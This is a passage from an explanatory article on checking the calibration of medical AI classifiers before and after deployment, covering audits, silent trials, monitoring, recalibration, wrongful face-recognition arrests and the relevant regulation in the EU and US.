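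Suppose a clinic photographs 50 patients in a day and the system rejects ten of the images as unreliable. If a new photograph takes five minutes and solves the problem half the time, the staff lose 50 minutes and still have to refer five patients to a hospital. Most of the five may have healthy eyes and travel unnecessarily. Any who can't afford the journey go unscreened, and one of them may be losing their sight. A risk–coverage curve treats all ten rejections as avoided risk and leaves out the lost staff time, unnecessary travel and missed screenings.

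Withholding answers is likely to be most disruptive in the clinics with the worst equipment. *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy* (2022) lists slow internet connections and problems with cameras and their operators among the obstacles to large-scale screening. A threshold that rejects few images in a well-equipped hospital may reject many in a small clinic, where a rejection is also harder to deal with.

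Studies can understate how many patients get no answer by leaving out those whose eyes could not be photographed. *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, a study at nine Thai primary care sites, excluded these patients. If a clinic can't photograph 50 of its 1,000 patients and the system rejects images from another 200, the system gives an answer for 79% of the patients with photographs but only 75% of those who came to be screened.

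## Which checks before and after deployment would catch a misleading estimate?

A threshold, a prediction set or a plain percentage protects patients only if it works at the hospital that uses it. The clinician at hospital B can't tell from her screen that the displayed 95% is wrong, so the hospital has to find out, with some checks before the classifier goes live and others afterwards.

| Check | What it can detect | What it misses | Labels it needs |
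|---|---|---|---|
| Local calibration audit | Scores that are too high or too low at this site | Later changes, and how people respond to the scores | Confirmed diagnoses for a random sample in each confidence band |
| Silent trial | Problems that appear only with live data, such as unusable images | How people respond to the scores | Confirmed diagnoses, as they arrive |
| Test of people and classifier together | Overreliance and underreliance | Habits that form over months | Past cases with confirmed diagnoses, including confident errors |
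| Input monitoring | New equipment or a different mix of patients | Changes in what the same image implies | None |
| Scheduled recalibration | Drift in average accuracy, which it also corrects | Wrong answers that have the same scores as right ones | Recent cases for fitting, and others for testing |
| Rule for hiding scores or stopping use | Nothing by itself, but it limits the harm once another check fails | Whatever the other checks miss | The same labels as the check that triggers it |

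### How many cases a local audit needs

A local calibration audit compares stated confidence with observed accuracy on labelled cases from the site where people will use the classifier. Staff draw a random sample of scans from one confidence band, confirm the diagnoses and count the right answers. If the true accuracy in the band is $p$ and the sample has $n$ cases, the standard error of the observed accuracy is

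$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a band stated as 95%, the standard error of the observed accuracy is about 1.5 percentage points with 200 cases and just under 3.5 points with 40. Hospital B's 160 right answers out of 200 fall 15 points short of 95%. That is nearly ten standard errors, so chance can't explain the gap. Even 40 cases would usually reveal a gap this large.

Smaller gaps between the displayed score and actual accuracy are harder to find. Suppose the hospital sets its alarm so that a correct 95% score would trigger it in about one audit in twenty. The alarm then requires at least 5 errors in 40 cases, or 16 in 200. If answers displayed at 95% are right only 90% of the time, the audit will raise the alarm 37% of the time with 40 cases and 86% of the time with 200. An audit of 40 cases that finds no problem is therefore weak evidence that the score is right.

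Halving the standard error takes four times as many cases. To measure an accuracy near 95% to within 2 points, the hospital needs about 460 cases in that band. If a fifth of all scans fall in the band, a random sample of 1,000 scans will contain about 200 of them. The classifier scores every scan, even those without a confirmed diagnosis, so staff can save work by sampling directly from the band. If they sample some bands more heavily than others, they must weight each band by its share of all scans when they calculate expected calibration error (ECE).

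The labels can also bias the audit. A radiologist who has already seen "pneumonia, 95%" may lean towards pneumonia, and the audit would then count some mistakes that the radiologist and classifier share as correct answers. Whoever confirms the diagnoses should not know what the classifier answered. The sample must also include patients the hospital sent home, because the classifier's missed cases are among them. Staff should count "pneumonia" and "healthy" answers separately, because errors in the two can cancel out, as they did at the screening clinic.

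### Setting a pass mark

The hospital should decide what counts as a failure before it sees the results. *Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) describes a five-step way to do this. Developers collect the requirements for the uncertainty estimate, turn them into measurable acceptance criteria, choose a method, test the quality of its estimates and then look for systematic weaknesses. In one example, a medical system must not outline organs on a CT scan unless it is 99.5% certain. To turn that requirement into a criterion, the developers have to say which errors count and how many cases they will test.

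Diagnostic coverage is a useful measure for such a criterion. ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, uses the term for how well a detector catches faults. *Making the Relationship between Uncertainty Estimation and Safety Less Uncertain* (Aravantinos and Schlicht, 2020) treats an uncertainty estimate as a fault detector, which either warns of a wrong answer or fails to. In the earlier example of a classifier that withholds answers below 70% confidence, the threshold caught 70 of 130 wrong answers, so its diagnostic coverage was 54%.

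Aravantinos and Schlicht also want engineers to list faults by their consequences. For a self-driving car, failing to detect a pedestrian is a different fault from failing to detect a bicycle, and each may need its own limit. A hospital could likewise set a stricter limit for cancers classified as harmless than for harmless lumps classified as cancer. But each limit needs its own labelled cases, and the most serious faults are often rare.

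### When zero errors are too little evidence

Suppose a classifier makes no serious errors in a test with 65 severe cases. If its true error rate were 4.5%, it would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 65 cases without an error. In general, if $n$ cases produce no errors, the highest error rate that the test cannot rule out is

$$1 - \eta^{1/n}$$

where $\eta$ is the accepted chance of passing a classifier that is worse than the limit. With $\eta$ at 5%, ruling out an error rate above 1% takes 299 severe cases without a single error. Ruling out one above 0.5%, in keeping with the 99.5% requirement for CT scans, takes 598.

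Li and Yu (2026), in *Certify, Report, or Refuse*, show how much harder this becomes when developers test many versions of a system. Their method uses a finished classifier's probabilities to choose both a prediction set and an action, such as routine follow-up or urgent referral. It penalises actions that would be harmful if the patient had a severe condition, and varying the strength of the penalty produces a family of possible decision rules. They then use separate labelled cases to test how often each rule's sets include the right diagnosis and how often severe cases receive a harmful action.

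The more rules someone tests, the more likely a bad one is to pass by luck. Li and Yu therefore allow each test a much smaller chance of a false pass. For the retinal photographs in their study, this chance, $\eta$, was about one in 10,000. The selected rule made no errors in the 65 severe cases, but the upper limit on its error rate was 13.22%. The table gives the number of severe cases each dataset would need, assuming no errors.

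| Images | Severe cases available | Needed for a 1% limit | Needed for a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (COVID-19) | 366 | 1,233 | 242 |
| Skin lesions | 344 | 1,015 | 199 |
| Retinal photographs | 65 | 918 | 180 |

None of the three datasets could support a 1% limit. At 5%, the chest X-ray and skin-lesion systems passed overall, but the claim for one rare skin cancer, squamous cell carcinoma, failed. The test had only 42 such cases, and even with no errors among them, the upper limit was 21.56%. The overall result therefore did not show whether the system was safe for patients with this cancer.

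A hospital can lower these numbers by testing fewer rules. When Li and Yu narrowed the chest X-ray candidates to one before the final test, the requirement for a 1% limit fell from 1,233 to 459 severe cases, which was still more than they had. They had to choose that candidate using separate data, because picking the rule that did best in the final test would have meant testing all of them. If a rare disease affects one patient in fifty, the hospital must examine about 23,000 people to find 459 cases.

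Reducing errors can also have serious drawbacks. On the chest X-rays, the penalty cut harmful actions on severe cases from 4.68% to 0.54%, but it tripled the average loss that Li and Yu assigned to the system's decisions. On the skin lesions, the prediction sets contained about six of the eight possible diagnoses on average. When Li and Yu added an option to refer the patient and assigned it a low loss, the chest X-ray system referred everyone. Anyone who claims that a system is safe should therefore also report the size of its prediction sets and the number of referrals.

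### A silent trial

An audit on stored scans can miss problems that appear only in live use. In a silent trial, the classifier runs on new cases as they arrive, but the clinicians treating the patients don't see its answers. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines silent trials as prospective testing in the intended clinical setting that does not affect patient care.

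A silent trial runs the classifier on live cases without showing clinicians its answers. This tests the classifier on the blurred images and incomplete records that stored collections often leave out. The trial also shows how many cases would fall below a confidence threshold and go back to staff. Because clinicians make their diagnoses without the classifier's help, its answers don't influence the labels used to check it. At hospital B, a silent trial would have revealed the 40 wrong answers before any of them could mislead a clinician.

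The main drawback of a silent test is the time it takes. A hospital that takes 60 scans a day, with a fifth of them in the 95% band, would collect 200 cases for that band in about 17 days, but confirming the diagnoses could take months. Staff also need to decide in advance what to do if a hidden answer points to a cancer that the doctors seem to have missed. Telling the doctors protects the patient, but the test is then no longer silent for that case.

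Silent trials are not yet standardized, so passing one can mean different things. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026), which announces a worldwide review of these trials, describes a lack of clear guidelines and huge variation in how researchers run them and what they measure. A hospital that buys a classifier because it passed such a trial should ask whether the trial measured calibration, and in which patients.

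Li and Yu recommend a silent trial after their tests on stored images and before clinical use. The trial could measure harmful actions, check the evidence for each subgroup and predict the number of referrals. A supervised study would then measure how often clinicians override the system, how long urgent cases wait and what happens to patients.

### Testing people and the classifier together

The hospital can test how clinicians respond to a confident wrong answer by giving its own staff past cases on the display they will use in practice. Neither an audit nor a silent trial tests this, but the silent trial provides realistic cases because it has already collected the classifier's mistakes at that site.

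A random test sample would contain too few confident mistakes. Among 100 answers scored at 95%, hospital A would expect only five errors. Organisers can add more, then weight the results by how often errors occur in practice. Suppose readers get 92% of the scans right when the classifier is right and 55% when it is confidently wrong. At hospital A, where the classifier gets 190 of 200 scans right, they would get about 180 right, no better than the reader who is right 90% of the time on her own. At hospital B, where the classifier gets 160 right, they would get only about 169 right.

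The calculation assumes that people react to an error in the same way whether errors are common or rare. That is doubtful, because frequent errors may make people wary. It is therefore better to keep errors fairly uncommon and recruit more readers. For example, 20 readers who each see 100 cases, including 10 confident errors, would give 200 responses to errors, though these would be less informative than 200 independent ones.

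The test should include a group that reads the cases without AI. In at least part of the test, readers should record their own diagnosis before they see the classifier's answer. Randomly giving some readers accurate scores and others inflated ones would also show whether the score itself misleads them.

### Monitoring inputs and results

After the classifier goes live, software can compare new scans with earlier ones without waiting for diagnoses. It might record the scanner model, the brightness of the images and the share of scans in each confidence band. If a fifth of scans normally fall in the 95% band, then in a week with 420 scans, about 84 should fall there, with a standard deviation of about 8. A count of 120 in that band would be a clear sign that something had changed.

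This kind of monitoring can catch a new scanner or a faulty file conversion within days. But the hospital can't tell from unlabelled scans whether the additional high scores are right, and a change in how common a disease is may not alter how individual images look. The hospital therefore also needs a steady supply of confirmed diagnoses.

Suppose staff confirm 40 randomly chosen answers from the 95% band every month. They have to choose how many errors will trigger an alarm:

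| Alarm threshold | Chance of a false alarm within a year | Chance per month of catching a fall to 90% accuracy | Chance per month of catching a fall to 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 errors in 40 | 45% | 37% | 92% |
| 7 errors in 40 | 4% | 10% | 71% |

The lower threshold would cause a false alarm in nearly half of all years, and staff who investigate too many false alarms may start to ignore them all. The higher threshold usually catches a collapse like hospital B's within a month or two, but could miss a smaller decline for much longer. Pooling five months of results gives 200 cases, enough to catch most falls to 90%, but only if the decline began at least five months earlier. If diagnoses take three months to confirm, every alarm comes three months later.

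### Recalibrating on a schedule

When monitoring shows that the scores have drifted, developers can refit the temperature or another correction to recent cases from the site. At hospital B, this would lower the displayed 95% to about 80%, though it would not help clinicians spot the 40 errors.

Frequent updates based on few cases can make the score worse. If the true accuracy is 80%, a sample of 40 has a standard error of 6.3 percentage points, so the new score could be 10 points off. Developers should test each correction on labelled cases they did not use to fit it, and keep the old correction if the new one is no better. A change of scanner or software is a good reason for an extra, unscheduled check.

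Recalibration also changes what the numbers mean to the people who use them. A clinician who has learned that "95%" means about 80% may discount a corrected 80% as well. A rule that sends every answer below 85% to a second reader would now apply to all of hospital B's answers. Staff need to know when the scale changes, and the hospital has to review its thresholds at the same time.

### When to hide the score or stop

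A check helps only if someone has the authority to act when it fails. The hospital should name that person in advance and decide which results will lead to which actions.

Hiding the score makes sense when the answers are still useful but the percentages are wrong. Suppose a classifier displays 99% confidence but is right 93% of the time, on scans that clinicians get right 90% of the time. The hospital could keep showing the answers and remove the percentage until developers correct it. At hospital B, where clinicians do better without the classifier, removing the score would not be enough, because experts sometimes follow wrong answers shown without a score.

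Hiding answers for individual patients is also risky, because clinicians may take a missing answer to mean the disease is absent. If the problem affects one scanner or one group of patients, the hospital can switch the classifier off for that whole scanner or group and explain why. It also needs enough staff to read those scans without the classifier. The same rule should state what would allow the classifier back into use, such as a new local audit with enough cases.

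### Two arrests after a face-recognition match

Police use of face recognition shows what can happen without these checks. The software turns a face into a numerical code. Unlike the classifiers discussed so far, it then compares that code with those of stored photographs and lists the most similar people, each with a similarity score. The score measures how close two codes are, so a score of 93% does not mean a 93% chance that the two photographs show the same person.

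The difference is important because the database is so large. According to the American Civil Liberties Union's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed on behalf of Robert Dillon, a face-recognition system shared by Florida police held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. If only one in a million photographs of other people scored 93% or more against a picture of the suspect, a search would still return about 38 of them, and every match would be wrong if the suspect were not in the database.

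In November 2023, a man tried to lure a child away from a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida. A sergeant at the Jacksonville sheriff's office ran surveillance images through face-recognition software. In notes quoted by the ACLU, the investigating officer described the result as "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon, who lived more than 300 miles away. The officer repeated the phrase in his application for an arrest warrant. Police arrested Dillon in August 2024, and prosecutors later dropped the charges.

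The notes and the warrant show that the number reached the officer and the judge, but not what the software displayed to the sergeant or how much the number influenced anyone. The officer also had a witness, the restaurant's manager, who picked Dillon's photograph out of six and said she was 100% sure. The ACLU argues that her choice was not independent evidence. The software had selected Dillon because he looked like the suspect, while the police had chosen the other five because they looked like Dillon, so he was likely to be the closest match in the set.

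Several checks on the match were missing or ignored. A search of licence-plate cameras found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county around the day of the crime, and the manager had called the suspect a regular customer. The ACLU says the officer left both facts out of the warrant application. It also believes, but has not yet proved, that the pictures were poorly lit phone photographs of a computer screen and that nobody checked their quality before they were used to search for a match. Checking image quality is a simple form of input monitoring that could have stopped that search or added a warning to the result.

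The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the shared system, blames the police. Biometric Update's *US police facial recognition pioneer blames user error for wrongful arrest* reports that the office's response to the lawsuit said results are never "matches" and called the arrest "a people problem". The criticism of the officer is fair, but the phrase "93% match" encourages this mistake, and a test that showed officers false matches could have revealed the problem before a real case did. An older ACLU article, *The Untold Number of People Implicated in Crimes They Didn't Commit*, adds that the Pinellas office did not audit searches. Without an audit, nobody could say how often a top candidate with a score of 93% was the right person.

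The case of Jason Killinger shows the effect of a score more clearly, because a body camera recorded the officer's reasoning. In September 2023, software at the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, matched Killinger to a man the casino had banned. Guards told the officer that the match was 100%, according to Keyser-Cooper's *Complaint* (2025), which Killinger's lawyer filed in court. Killinger showed a driving licence in his own name. The officer found that both men's licences were valid but still suspected that one man had two identities. He told his supervisor that he doubted Killinger's account "because their software is pretty cool".

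The two licences gave different heights, weights and eye colours, and Killinger was carrying a casino membership card in his own name. The officer arrested him anyway, and fingerprints taken at the jail confirmed that he was Killinger. The record is good evidence that the officer trusted the match over strong evidence against it. The source of the 100% figure is less clear, since the guards may have been summarising what they saw on the screen.

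The officer has said he made up to hundreds of similar arrests, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. If so, the department could have run a basic local audit by using fingerprints from those arrests to count how often the software was right. The audit would have missed people the software failed to recognise.

These cases cannot show how common such mistakes are. In *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), the ACLU counted 15 known wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States, but there is no count of the searches that led to them, and wrongly identified people may never learn that police used the software. The mistake can also happen without a high score. In an earlier Jacksonville case, which the ACLU also describes in its complaint, an analyst told officers that a man was the likely culprit even though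 the software's confidence was low.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes the broadest binding duties. For high-risk systems, which include many medical devices and police uses of face recognition, developers must achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and state it in the instructions, along with the metrics they used. They must design the system so that people can oversee it, override it and stay aware of automation bias, and they must monitor it after sale. Organisations that use a high-risk system must also monitor it, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Police may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on a face-recognition result from recorded footage.

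Most of these duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment taking effect that month had postponed them to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Even then, the Act will not specifically require developers to report calibration or to test whether users understand a confidence score. A developer could satisfy the wording on accuracy by reporting how often the system is right. Sicking and colleagues designed their tests partly to supply the technical evidence that such laws require, but the law does not oblige anyone to use them.

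In the United States, software that analyses medical images is a medical device, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most such products before sale. One binding regulation comes close to requiring a test with users. Developers of software that helps radiologists judge whether a lesion is cancer must show that it improves the radiologists' performance and describe situations in which it may fail. But the test measures diagnostic accuracy, so software with badly calibrated scores could pass, and the test need not include a set number of cases in which the software is confident but wrong.

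The FDA's broader advice on AI is not binding. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency recommended that developers report performance for different groups of patients, with margins of error, and plan how they will monitor the device after sale. US law also lets a manufacturer get planned changes approved in advance, which could include regular recalibration. A hospital that wants calibration figures for its own patients may still have to ask for them in its contract or produce them itself.

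US and European rules for large aircraft do not mention calibration, but they do require information for pilots to be clear, unambiguous and precise enough for the task. A regulator might object on those grounds to an icing aid that was right only 80% of the time when it reported 95% confidence. The EU's AI Act mostly leaves aircraft to aviation law. In 2024 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency recommended, but did not require, that developers of machine-learning systems monitor whether inputs stay within the range the system was designed for and whether the confidence of its outputs is high enough. Monitoring a confidence score is of little use, though, if nobody has checked the score against results.

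Older software standards do not provide a check for misleading estimates. Aravantinos and Schlicht explain that engineers can measure how often hardware fails at random, but failure rates for software are very hard to estimate. Standards therefore prescribe a careful development process, such as tests that run every line of code. Running every line of a neural network's code shows almost nothing about whether predictions it scores at 95% are correct 95% of the time.

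For American police, most safeguards are guidance or internal policy. A template from the US Bureau of Justice Assistance treats face-recognition results as advisory and insufficient to justify an arrest without further investigation, according to Biometric Update's *Nevada facial recognition project draws scrutiny over privacy, police oversight*. The Jacksonville Beach police had a similar written policy when they arrested Dillon, but the ACLU points out in its complaint that the policy did not cover how to judge the quality of an image, what further evidence officers needed or what they had to tell a judge. Detroit and Indiana go further and prohibit arrests based only on a face-recognition result and a photo line-up, however high the score.
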